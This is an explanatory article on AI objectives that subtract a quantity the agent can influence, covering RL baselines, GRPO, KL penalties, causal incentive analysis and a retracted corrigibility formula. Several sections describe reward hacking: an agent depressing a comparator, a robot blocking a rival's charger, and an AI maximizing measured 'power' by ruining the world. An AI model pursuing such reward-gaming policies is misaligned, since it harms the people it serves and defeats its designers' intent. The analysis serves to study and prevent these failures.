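# Objectives that subtract a quantity the agent can lower

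## What kinds of objective subtract something the agent can affect?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the number that training or planning is meant to maximize. Many objectives subtract one quantity from another. A developer may score a system by how far it beats an average, how much it improves on its own earlier attempt, how well it does a job minus a penalty for damage along the way, or how far it outdoes a rival. The system's own behaviour can often affect the subtracted quantity. When it can, the system can raise its score either by doing the job better or by lowering that quantity. The developer wants the quantity lowered if it measures damage, but not if it is the result of an earlier attempt, because the system could then score higher by making that attempt worse.

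### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system, including a model still in training, that chooses actions and whose behaviour an objective scores. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a policy as roughly a mapping from the situations an agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. A policy can be a small lookup table, but in current systems it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Many training programs simplify this by treating a whole answer as one action.

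A reward is a number that marks how desirable an action or a situation is. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, receives rewards, and by trial and error moves towards a policy that collects more of them. The usual objective is the expected total:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The value of a situation is the agent's expected return from that point on.

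In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score for a new answer becomes the reward. For mathematics or programming, a checking program can supply the reward instead, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the learning step to the product of a direction and a number. The direction is the change to the language model's weights that would make the answer it has just given more likely, and the number measures how good that answer was. If the number is positive, the answer becomes more likely in future, and if it is negative, less likely.

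### Why designers subtract

The objectives that matter here share the form

J = A − B

where A is something the designer wants more of and B is the subtracted term. Often B has a weight in front of it, A − λB, and the size of λ sets how much of A the agent should be willing to give up for one unit less of B. Designers subtract for several reasons, and the reasons do not all carry the same risk.

The simplest reason to subtract a quantity is to give the scale a zero. A school can learn little about a teacher from a test score of 70 unless it knows what the pupils could do beforehand. If the school subtracts their earlier score, zero means that the pupils learned nothing.

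Another reason to subtract a quantity is to reduce noise. Suppose every answer a model gives earns between 90 and 100. All the scores are positive, so each learning step makes the latest answer more likely, good or bad, and good answers gain on bad ones only because their increases are slightly larger. With few samples, much of the result depends on chance. If the training program first subtracts a baseline of 95, answers that score above it become more likely and answers below it less likely. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a baseline as a reference point. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the variance of the rewards, but it lowers the variance of the estimated learning step.

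This kind of subtraction does not change the aim of training, and the algebra is short. The learning step for an answer y is (r(y) − b)∇log π(y), where ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. On average over the answers the policy might give, the part that contains b comes to

b · Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. The baseline drops out, provided that b does not depend on the particular answer under evaluation. Training still maximises A alone, even though a minus sign appears in the code. Things are different when the designer puts B into the reward itself, so that a lower B counts as a better result.

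Subtraction can also adjust for difficulty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that developers often use to train models on reasoning tasks, has the model answer the same question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in four to a hard question is correct, the average is 0.25 and the correct answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If three answers in four to an easy question are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer scores 0.25, a third as much as on the hard question, and the wrong one scores −0.75. (The original method then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the sizes of the scores but not their signs.) A related method, REINFORCE Leave One Out, subtracts the average reward of the other answers only, so the correct answer to the hard question scores 1 and each correct answer to the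 easy one scores 1/3. Lambert points out that this makes the baseline independent of the answer being scored, as the algebra above requires.

Designers also subtract penalties to restrain an agent. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained too hard to raise its score can drift into repeated text or nonsense. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a fixed copy of the language model usually made just before reinforcement learning begins, and penalize the language model during training for departing from it. Lambert reports that most RLHF programs as of 2026 include such a penalty, though many developers of reasoning models have switched it off. A single training rule can subtract different kinds of quantity. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses a rule that subtracts both a baseline b, which only reduces noise, and a weighted term that penalizes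 the policy for departing from a frozen reference.

Finally, a designer may train the agent against a rival that is also learning, because a fixed set of exercises stops being useful once the agent has mastered it, while a learning rival can stay difficult. The designer then scores the agent on its own success minus the rival's.

### Comparators and penalties

The subtracted term in an objective can be a comparator or a penalty. A comparator measures how well something else did, such as a baseline, an earlier attempt or a rival. The designer subtracts it to see how the agent did relative to it, not to make it fall. A penalty measures something unwanted that the designer does want to reduce.

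A school might pay a tutor the pupil's final test score minus their first. If the pupil starts at 50 and finishes at 70, the tutor earns 20. The tutor could earn 25 by teaching better and raising the final score to 75. The tutor could also earn 25 by leaving the final score at 70 and getting the first one down to 45, perhaps by holding the first test late on a Friday and telling the pupil that it does not count.

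| | Final score (A) | First score (B) | Pay (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teaching | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Better teaching | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Depressed first test | 70 | 45 | 25 |

The school pays the same amount for better teaching and for a lowered first score, though only better teaching leaves the pupil knowing more. The first score is a comparator, and any lowering of it by the tutor is a failure, whether the tutor spoils the measurement, as with the Friday test, or somehow makes the pupil actually know less at the start. In both cases the tutor has degraded the comparator, raising the pay by lowering the first score. If the school had tested the pupil before hiring the tutor, the first score would have been a fixed number that the tutor could not lower.

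Now suppose that the school cares about its pupils' free time, and pays the final score minus the weekly hours of homework. With a score of 70 and ten hours of homework, the tutor earns 60. A tutor who explains things so clearly that five hours are enough earns 65. Homework hours are a penalty here, and the school subtracts them because it wants the tutor to lower them. But a tutor can also earn more without giving pupils more free time. The tutor might write "five" in the log while the pupil still works for ten, or might move the other five hours into the pupil's lunch breaks, which does reduce homework but takes away free time that the formula does not count.

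Which kind of term B is depends on whether the designer would be pleased if B fell and nothing else changed, and the formula alone doesn't show this. The designer would be pleased by fewer hours of homework, but not by a lower first test score.

### The main families

**Advantage over a counterfactual** is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened under a different action, policy or set of values. *Definitions & Background*, the glossary to Lambert's book, defines the advantage of an action in ordinary reinforcement learning as its expected return minus the expected return from the situation in which the agent took it. Some proposals for AI systems that empower people use a similar difference as the goal. They measure a person's power as how well the world suits that person when they act on their own values, minus how well it would suit them if they acted on other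 values.

**Gain over an earlier attempt or a reference program** is the score of the new result minus the score of the old one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) adds a bonus α(r₂ − r₁) to train a model to correct itself, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the model's first and second attempts at a question. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) uses the same bonus with α set to 10, so a change from wrong to right adds 10, a change from right to wrong subtracts 10, and two equally good attempts add nothing. With a reference program, the agent's reward might be the speed of its own code minus the speed of the code it set out to improve.

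**A side-effect penalty** gives the agent its task reward minus a weighted measure of how much it has changed its surroundings. It is meant to keep a robot sent to fetch a box from knocking over a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases.

**A KL penalty** gives a language model its reward minus a weight times its divergence from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and the divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

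D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained model moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the reference model had instead given the first answer 1% and the second 99%, the divergence would be about 3.8. The penalty is therefore largest when the trained model often writes things the reference model would almost never write.

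**A preference margin** is the score of the answer people preferred minus the score of the answer they rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is its log probability under the model being trained minus its log probability under the reference model. The rejected answer's score works as a penalty because the designer wants that answer to become less likely, mainly so that the preferred answer can replace it.

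**Regret** is the best return that was available minus the return the agent obtained. An agent that earned 8 where 10 was possible has a regret of 2. Designers try to minimize regret, which is the same as maximizing the obtained return minus the best available return. The best available return is a comparator, a standard for judging the agent's choices, and the designer would prefer it to be high.

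**An adversarial loss** scores the agent on its own success minus the success of another learner. In the simplest case, the two learners' scores always add up to zero. The designer wants the agent to outperform a rival at full strength, because an agent learns little from beating a weak one.

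## When does lowering the subtracted term pay?

An agent with the objective A − B can gain by lowering B only if its behaviour affects B. The gain then depends on how easily the agent can lower B compared with raising A.

### The basic result

Let A(π) and B(π) be the expected values of A and B when the agent follows policy π, so that J(π) = A(π) − λB(π). For any two policies π and π′,

J(π) − J(π′) = [A(π) − A(π′)] − λ[B(π) − B(π′)]

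If B has the same expected value under every policy, the last bracket is zero, and any two policies differ by the same amount in J as in A. J and A therefore rank policies in the same order. The condition allows B to be large, random and unknown in advance. In the tutoring example, the first test meets the condition if the school gives it before hiring the tutor, because the tutor then cannot affect the score.

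If B does depend on the policy, a change of policy raises the score whenever the change in A is greater than λ times the change in B. The agent therefore gains from lowering B by one unit if doing so lowers A by less than λ units. With λ = 1, an action that lowers A by 2 points and B by 3 raises the score by 1, although the agent has done the job worse.

Suppose A starts at 20, B starts at 12, λ = 1, and the agent has ten units of effort. Each unit either adds 1 to A or subtracts 3 from B, and B cannot fall below zero.

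| Use of effort | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Ten units on A | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Four units on B, six on A | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The agent does best by spending four units on B, which brings it to zero, and the other six on A. If B is a comparator, the designer sees a margin of 26 instead of 18 but gets 4 points less of what they wanted. If B is an accurate measure of damage, this division of effort is what the designer asked for. Without the floor at zero, the agent would spend all ten units on B and never improve A.

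A smaller weight on B can remove the agent's incentive to lower it. Here, lowering B raises the objective more than working on A only while 3λ is greater than 1, so with λ below one third the agent goes back to working on A. But a designer who subtracts only 0.3 times the baseline is no longer measuring the gain over the baseline. The threshold also falls if the agent finds a more efficient way to lower B. If one unit of effort could take 30 off B, λ would have to be below one thirtieth.

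### Checking the route with a causal diagram

A designer can sometimes rule out the problem without knowing any of these numbers by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram represents a decision problem with a square for the agent's decision, a diamond for its score (its "utility"), and circles for everything else that matters. Arrows into the square show what the agent knows when it decides. All other arrows run from causes to effects.

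Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X when influencing X is a means to a different score. To test for one, take a policy that is optimal for the agent and keep all the effects of its decision except the effect on X. Give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

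E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score. Suppose the tutor can choose only when to hold the first test. The best choice is late on Friday, which pays 25. If the first score alone went back from 45 to 50, the pay would be 20, so the tutor has an instrumental control incentive on the first score. If the school had already tested the pupil, the first score would be 50 whatever the tutor chose, the pay would be 20 in both calculations, and there would be no incentive.

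Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. A subtracted term B always has an arrow to the score, because the score's formula contains B, so the designer only has to look for a path from the decision to B. If there is none, B takes the same value whatever the agent decides, and the replacement in the test changes nothing.

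A path in the diagram does not prove that the agent gains by following it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so it looks the same whether a unit of effort lowers B by 3 or by 0.001. And the designer can draw only the causal routes they know about, so the analysis will miss an overlooked shared file or an unexpected effect on a person.

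The criterion applies to penalties as well. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, consider a recommender system that pays a penalty when a user's preferences move away from a baseline. The preferences still lie between the system's decision and its score, so the system may gain by keeping the user from developing new interests. (Their alternative, a path-specific objective, leaves effects through the user's preferences out of what the system optimizes.)

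### Foresight and reinforcement

An agent can come to lower B without knowing it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns only whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. Knowing that an incentive exists therefore does not tell us how an agent might come to act on it.

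A planner uses a model of its actions' effects to predict the score of each plan, then picks the plan with the highest score. If its model includes the effect of a Friday test on the first score, it can choose the Friday test on its first day, before anyone has tried one.

A training process needs no such model. It samples actions, scores them, and makes the ones with high scores more likely. Suppose a tutoring program picks the Friday test with probability p, and a single adjustable number, the log odds of p, controls that choice. The average learning step on that number is

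p(1 − p)(25 − 20)

which is 1.25 when p is one half and stays positive until p reaches 1. The program ends up holding nearly all its first tests on Fridays, although nothing in the calculation represents the fact that tired pupils score lower. In their discussion of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

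Training can reinforce only what the agent happens to do, a limitation that planning lacks. If p starts at 0.001, the average step is about 250 times smaller than when p is 0.5, and if the program never picks a Friday test, it never learns to pick one. A trained agent may therefore miss a way of lowering B that a planner would find at once. It may also learn one that nobody foresaw, because training reinforces an action that lowers B by accident as much as one that lowers it deliberately.

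### Why blocking the gradient is not enough

Developers can use a stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat B as a constant when it computes the learning step. Whether this helps depends on how the model's weights affect B. Sometimes the formula for B contains the weights, as with a KL penalty, which is calculated from the model's own probabilities. The program can then calculate directly how a small change in the weights would change B, and a stop-gradient removes that calculation. But the weights also determine which actions the agent takes, and those actions can change B in the world. A stop-gradient does not remove this effect.

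The learning step for a sampled action y is

(A(y) − B(y))∇log π(y)

where the program treats the number in brackets as fixed. If y lowered B, that number is larger, and the step makes y more likely by a larger amount. The tutoring program had no gradient through the first score at any point. It received the score as a plain number, and the Friday test still became more common.

This is how reinforcement learning for language models ordinarily works. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the advantages in such training as fixed multipliers that pass no gradient back to the policy. To avoid reinforcing actions that lower B, a developer has to either keep the agent's actions from affecting B or give those actions no credit for lowering it. Self-correction training does the second when it assigns credit turn by turn.

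### Baselines that depend on the action

An ordinary baseline drops out of the average learning step. If the baseline depends on the answer under evaluation, the same algebra gives a different result:

Σ π(y)b(y)∇log π(y) = Σ b(y)∇π(y) = ∇E[b(y)]

Here b(y), which was introduced to reduce noise, is a fixed number for each answer. The gradient of E[b(y)] is generally not zero, so subtracting b(y) changes the training objective from E[r(y)] to E[r(y)] − E[b(y)].

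Suppose a model can give two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. Subtracting the same baseline from both leaves the better answer 0.2 ahead. But if the baseline is 0.9 for the better answer and 0.2 for the worse one, the differences are 0.1 and 0.6, and training moves the model towards the worse answer. Adding ∇E[b(y)] back to the learning step corrects this.

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined several methods that used action-dependent baselines and were supposed to include the correction. They found that the learned baselines did not reduce variance noticeably more than ordinary ones on common test tasks, so they searched the published code for the source of the reported gains. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main part of the learning step but not the correction, so the two no longer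 cancelled. When they rescaled both parts, Q-Prop did about as well as an established method without such a baseline. The published version did better than either on two simulated robots, so the bias was useful there, but the original explanation of the gains was wrong.

They also describe how a baseline can stop learning altogether. Some programs fitted the baseline to a batch of results and then used it to evaluate the same batch. A flexible enough network can match every result in the batch, so each reward minus its baseline is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

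A baseline may still use a great deal of information. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, it is sufficient for the extra information to be independent of the model's next token, given everything the model has written so far. In their Sudoku experiment, the baseline network saw the solved grid, which was hidden from the model playing the game. The solution met this condition because it existed before the model made any move. The model's later reward does not meet it, because the next token can affect that reward.

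### Groups of answers to the same question

The group average that GRPO subtracts includes the answer under evaluation. That seems to break the rule, but the dependence only changes the size of the step. Let rᵢ be the reward of one answer in a group of G, and let m be the average reward of the others. The group average is (rᵢ + (G − 1)m)/G, so

rᵢ − group average = [G·rᵢ − rᵢ − (G − 1)m]/G = (1 − 1/G)(rᵢ − m)

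With four answers in a group, the GRPO advantage is always three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage. Dividing each advantage by the spread of the advantages in its group cancels this constant factor, so the two methods then give identical values, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows why m has no effect on the average learning step. The model produces the answers independently, so the average of another answer's reward times ∇log π(yᵢ) is the product of their averages, which is zero because the average of ∇log π(yᵢ) is zero. Nothing the model writes in one answer can change the reward of another, so training cannot reinforce an answer for lowering the others' rewards, even though it would score higher if they did worse.

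Making the whole policy worse does not increase the expected value of rᵢ − m, because all the answers come from the same policy, so rᵢ and m fall equally on average. That expected value is zero for every policy. Training can still improve the policy because each learning step credits an answer for its own reward while treating the other rewards as fixed.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation complicates the exact result, because the standard deviation also depends on rᵢ. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, notes that the proof of unbiasedness does not carry over to that version. The division changes how strongly training weights different groups, but it does not let one answer affect another's reward.

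### When the runs share an environment

All this changes if one run can affect another, but not if the runs merely share the same luck. Sakib trained an agent to handle customer requests with software tools that sometimes failed. In one design, every run in a group faced the same schedule of failures, so their rewards tended to rise and fall together. But no run could cause a failure in another, so the leave-one-out baseline remained unbiased.

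*Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) trains agents to edit spreadsheets and warns that if several runs use the same workbook, one can overwrite another's edits or corrupt the file that determines its reward. A run that damaged the others' work this way would lower their average reward and receive a larger advantage, so training would make its actions more likely. *Spreadsheet-RL* avoids this by giving each run its own copy of the workbook.

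Some tasks require agents to interact. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four language-model agents that could message one another. Every agent on a team received the same reward, and the training program compared eight independent team attempts at each problem. An agent could not gain by making a teammate fail, because the failure would count against its own team, and it could not affect the other teams. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own success instead, cooperation suffered.

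Runs can also affect one another through the reward formula alone. Developers who want varied answers may reward each answer partly for being different from the rest of its group, so that changing one answer changes the rewards of all the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that for rewards that treat the other answers symmetrically, GRPO on average credits an answer with

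its own reward − (its total effect on the others' rewards)/(K − 1)

where K is the size of the group. Take a group of four and an answer that adds 1 to its own reward but takes 0.5 from each of the other three. The group as a whole loses 0.5. GRPO credits the answer with 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, which is more than it would receive if it had left the others alone.

Gao and colleagues tested the consequences on a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers were meant to match the real spread of opinion there. The reward favoured common opinions but included a penalty for giving the same answer as others in the group. With two answers per question, the penalty for a repeated answer lowers both rewards equally, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts their average, leaving only the reward for common opinions.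 After 200 training steps, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer on 97% of the test items, and its squared error against the human answers had risen from 0.20 to 0.49. With groups of four and eight, the error fell only to about 0.18.

The model did not need to plan against its other answers for this to happen, and the reward formula did not contain the model's weights. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier paper called the method unbiased because the formula did not contain the weights. That argument covers the direct gradient through the reward, but not the credit each sampled answer receives for its effect on the others.

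### Difference rewards

Researchers on multi-agent systems had already studied how to reward one member of a team without giving it a reason to work against the others. One answer is to reward every agent with the team's total result, W. No agent then gains by harming the team, but in a large team each agent can hardly distinguish its own effect on W from everyone else's.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, describe a reward that subtracts those effects without giving the agent a way to exploit the subtraction:

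U = W(a, o) − D(o)

Here a is the agent's own action, o is the actions of all the others, and D can be any function of o. If the agent switches from a to a′ and the others don't change their actions, D cancels, and U changes by exactly as much as W. An action therefore raises the agent's reward only if it raises the team's result. A common choice, the "Wonderful Life" utility, sets D to the result the team would have had if the agent had taken some fixed action, such as doing nothing. Another sets D to the average of W over the actions the agent could have taken, much as a value baseline averages over possible answers.

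Wolpert and colleagues tried this on a packing problem where 20 agents each chose a bin for one item and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life utility used 3.3 bins on average, while agents with the team reward used 7.8. The Wonderful Life agents came within one bin of the best solution in 72% of their runs, and the team-reward agents never did.

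Gao and colleagues repair GRPO on the same principle. Their version credits an answer with the change in the group's average reward when that answer joins the group, multiplied by the size of the group, so the subtracted part comes from the other answers alone. On the survey questions, with two answers each, this reduced the error to 0.08. On a set of open-ended prompts, where they rewarded both quality and variety, the untrained model gave 4.3 distinct answers in ten attempts, the GRPO model 2.7 and the repaired version 4.6. The repaired version's single answers were lower in quality, scoring 8.5 on average against 9.0 for GRPO.

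The guarantee holds only if the other agents' actions stay the same when the agent changes its own, and they may not if the others act later and respond to what it did. Suppose three robots clean a building, and robot 1 cleans 10 rooms, robot 2 cleans 11 and robot 3 cleans 9. The total is 30 and the other two account for 20, so robot 1's difference reward is 10. The next morning, robot 1 blocks robot 2's charger. That day robot 2 cleans only 2 rooms, robot 1 cleans 13, and robot 3 again cleans 9. The total falls to 24, but if the designer calculates the subtracted term from what the other robots did that day, that term falls to 11 and robot 1's reward rises to 13.

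*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives a form of the Wonderful Life utility for such cases. It replaces the agent's action and everything that action affects with a fixed value before calculating the subtracted part. If robot 1 can affect robot 2 but not robot 3, only robot 3's 9 rooms remain in that part. Robot 1 then earns 21 on the ordinary day and 15 on the day it blocks the charger. This version requires the designer to know everything the agent can affect, as does a causal influence diagram.

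## Why would an agent rewarded for empowering a person ruin that person's world?

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a formula for a person's power, minus a baseline, that an AI system could try to maximize. The formula is part of a series of essays on "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST), which *0. CAST* (2024) introduces. Seventeen months later Harms found that an AI could score best by obeying the person in imaginary cases and ruining the world in the real case, and he retracted the formula in *Serious Flaws in CAST*.

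### What the formula was meant to measure

An AI system is corrigible if it helps the people responsible for it to correct it or shut it down. In the 2025 Doom Debates podcast episode *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms described a corrigible agent as one that robustly keeps its "human principal driving the situation", where the principal is the person the AI serves.

It is hard to add corrigibility to an AI that has some other goal. Suppose an AI earns a point for every paperclip it makes, or 100 points for shutting down if somebody presses a stop button. If it can make a million paperclips, it gains by making sure that nobody can press the button. Harms argued that corrigibility should be the AI's only top-level goal, and looked for a way to measure it. He started from the principal's power, meaning how far the principal's values shape the world through the principal's actions:

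power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here x is the state of the environment, including whatever the AI has set up in it. A set of values, v, is a function that gives every outcome a score, and v′ is a second such set. Both come independently from Q, a fixed distribution over the values a person might have. The outcomes d and d′ belong to two imagined cases:

- d is what happens if the person holds the values v′ but acts as someone with the values v would act.
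- d′ is what happens if the person holds the values v′ and acts on them.

The formula scores both outcomes by v.

The mismatch in the first case is deliberate. Harms first considered comparing the person's action with doing nothing. But an AI might read a person's body language and rearrange the world to suit them whatever they did. The person would get what they wanted, but their choices would make no difference, and Harms did not want to count that as power. If the person's action and values don't match, the AI can satisfy v only by following the action.

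The subtracted term makes a person's measured power zero when their instructions have no effect. In Harms's example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite nine times in ten. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. But she would eat something even if her orders had no effect, and a dish picked at random is worth 13.3 to her on average. Subtracting this leaves about 31. The result is about 57 if her servants always bring what she orders, and 0 if they ignore her orders and read her mind. Without the subtraction, an Alice who happened to like all three dishes would count as powerful however her servants behaved.

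Harms had already blocked one way of tampering with the measure. If Q were the AI's real estimate of the person's values, the AI could usually raise the person's measured power by making those values more random. Harms therefore fixed Q in advance, with more weight on simpler sets of values. The full objective took the gain in power over what it would be if the AI did nothing, and multiplied this gain by a factor that shrank if the AI changed the person's values. (The AI's choice of policy cannot affect how much power the person would have if it did nothing, so this second subtraction is harmless.)

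### How ruin scores higher than obedience

To show the flaw, Harms simplified the problem. Suppose that people's actions fully reveal the values behind them, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Its policy is then a function f(values, revealed preference). The first slot holds the values the person really has, and the second holds the values that their action expresses. The formula becomes

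power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Harms originally reasoned that the best policy was to satisfy whatever was in the second slot. In the first term, this satisfies v. In the subtracted term, the AI would gain from an outcome that was bad by v, but it cannot aim for such an outcome because v does not appear in f(v′, v′). If the AI stopped following the second slot, it would also risk lowering the first term.

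But the AI can compare the two slots. In the subtracted term they always match, while in the first term they match only if Q happens to produce the same values twice. This allows a different policy:

1. If the slots differ, do what the person's action asks for.
2. If the slots match, make the world as bad as possible by as many sets of values as possible.

The AI doesn't need to know v for the second step, because some outcomes are terrible by almost anyone's values. The second step also never lowers the AI's reward. If v and v′ are the same, f(v′, v) and f(v′, v′) are the same outcome, so the difference is zero however bad that outcome is.

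In real use, people's actions normally match their values, so the AI would normally follow the second step. The formula rewards obedience only when someone acts against their own values, which happens mostly in the formula's hypothetical cases.

A toy example, with invented numbers that are not from Harms, shows the size of the effect. Two sets of values are equally likely. An outcome scores 1 under a set of values it satisfies and 0 under one it doesn't, but if the AI ruins the world, the outcome scores −10 under both.

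| | Share of cases | Obedience | Ruin when the slots match |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 1/2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Power (average) | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Ruin lowers the first term from 1 to −4.5, but it lowers the subtracted term more, from 0.5 to −10. A worse ruin, at −100, would raise the power to 50.5. *Harms* kept all values within a fixed range, which limits the score, but the AI would still aim for the bottom of the range. More sets of values make the problem worse, because accidental matches become rarer. With a very large number of equally likely sets, obedience scores close to 1 and ruin close to 11.

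The factor that protects the person's values does not stop the AI from ruining the person's world, because the AI can wait until the person has acted and then ruin it without changing what the person cares about.

This policy works only if the AI can learn the person's values from something other than the action, such as body language, because the action alone doesn't show whether the slots match. An AI that saw only the action could still raise the measured power by lowering the subtracted term in another way, which Harms had noticed in 2024 but left for later. Suppose that in the toy case the AI can satisfy one set of values in a way that scores −10 under the other. If it always grants requests this way, the first term stays at 1 and the subtracted term averages (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, which gives a power of 5.5 again. The person gets what they asked for, but the AI destroys whatever people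 with other values would have cared about.

The evidence here is mathematical rather than experimental. It shows which policy scores best for an AI that can bring about any outcome and search all its options, but a weaker system might never find that policy. Harms also warned from the start that the measure would take too much computation to use at scale, and that developers should not put it at the centre of an AI's training.

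### Attempts to repair it

Harms considered two repairs, and a reader suggested another. The table applies each to the toy case.

| Version of the formula | Sets of values | Obedience | Ruin when the slots match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| No subtracted term | 2 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Extra counterfactual layer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half weight on the subtracted term | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
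| Half weight on the subtracted term | 3 | 0.83 | 2.33 |

Dropping the subtracted term makes obedience score far better than ruin, but it also gives the AI a reason to guess what the person wants. Suppose the person mumbles, so that their action reveals nothing about their values, and Q gives one set of values a probability of 90%. In the original formula, the two terms are equal whatever the AI does, so it gains nothing by guessing. Without the subtracted term, it can score 0.9 by satisfying the more probable values. Harms worried that if most sets of values would want the AI to gather power on the person's behalf, an AI with an ambiguous instruction might do so until somebody explained what they meant. It would still have a reason to help the person speak clearly, since it could score 1 if it knew what they wanted.

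The extra counterfactual layer uses a third set of values, v*, for the person in the subtracted term:

E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v*, v′))]

The slots now match equally often in both terms. Ruining the world when they match therefore lowers both terms by the same 5 points, so the AI gains nothing and loses what it would have gained by obeying. Harms thought this version would stop the AI from using the person's real values, but objected that it was more complicated, still had a minus sign and did not capture what power means. It also leaves the other exploit in place, since an AI that grants each request in the way that is worst according to the other values still scores 5.5.

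Harms added that a designer cannot solve the problem by choosing the AI's policy as if the person's values did not affect the AI's actions. If they do affect them, nobody can predict the policy's results. The designer would have to teach the AI to ignore those values.

A reviewer of *0. CAST* suspected that the ruin was fixable and wished somebody would check. The reviewer suggested, among other things, halving the subtracted term, but conceded that the AI could still gather resources and hand them to the user. In the toy case with two sets of values, halving barely works. Ruin lowers the first term by 5 points through accidental matches and gains 5 through the subtracted term, so the AI loses only the reward for obeying. With three sets, accidental matches happen a third of the time instead of half. Ruin then lowers the first term by only 3.3 points and still gains 5, so the AI again scores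 higher by causing it.

The AI can decide separately for each set of values whether to ruin the world of a person who holds it. By the same arithmetic, a bad enough ruin raises the AI's reward whenever Q gives that set of values a probability smaller than the weight on the subtracted term. With a weight of one half, only a person whose values have a probability of at least one half under Q is safe. Q is meant to cover an enormous range of possible values, so the weight would have to be close to zero to keep people safe, which is almost the same as dropping the term.

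The reader also proposed subtracting the result under other values or the result of taking no action, whichever is higher. This would keep the subtracted amount from falling below the no-action result, but it helps only if the AI cannot also lower that result.

Harms preferred to discard the definition "except to use as a cautionary tale", and *0. CAST* now has a note saying that the formalism "failed catastrophically". He still considers corrigibility a promising goal, but he learned to be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for a person's values, even values the person only might have had.

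As far as Harms could tell, none of the researchers who had read the essays had noticed the flaw. Few had examined the mathematics, and he knew of no MIRI colleague who had checked it seriously. One reader had asked whether the AI would gain by making everyone order pizza, if pizza was the easiest thing to supply. Harms replied that it would not, because people whose orders no longer depend on their values have zero power, and the reader agreed that the simple version with a single action looked fine. Another reader, reviewing the series, had given the formula little attention and doubted that formal definitions mattered for current ways of building AI. Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem that someone else had asked about.

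### Penalizing harm relative to a default

Comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can be much safer than this. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose penalizing an agent when a person ends up worse off than they would have been under some default action. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, so an agent that looks only at survival cannot choose between them. But treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

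For an action a with the result y, they define harm as

h = E[max{0, U(default) − U(a, y)}]

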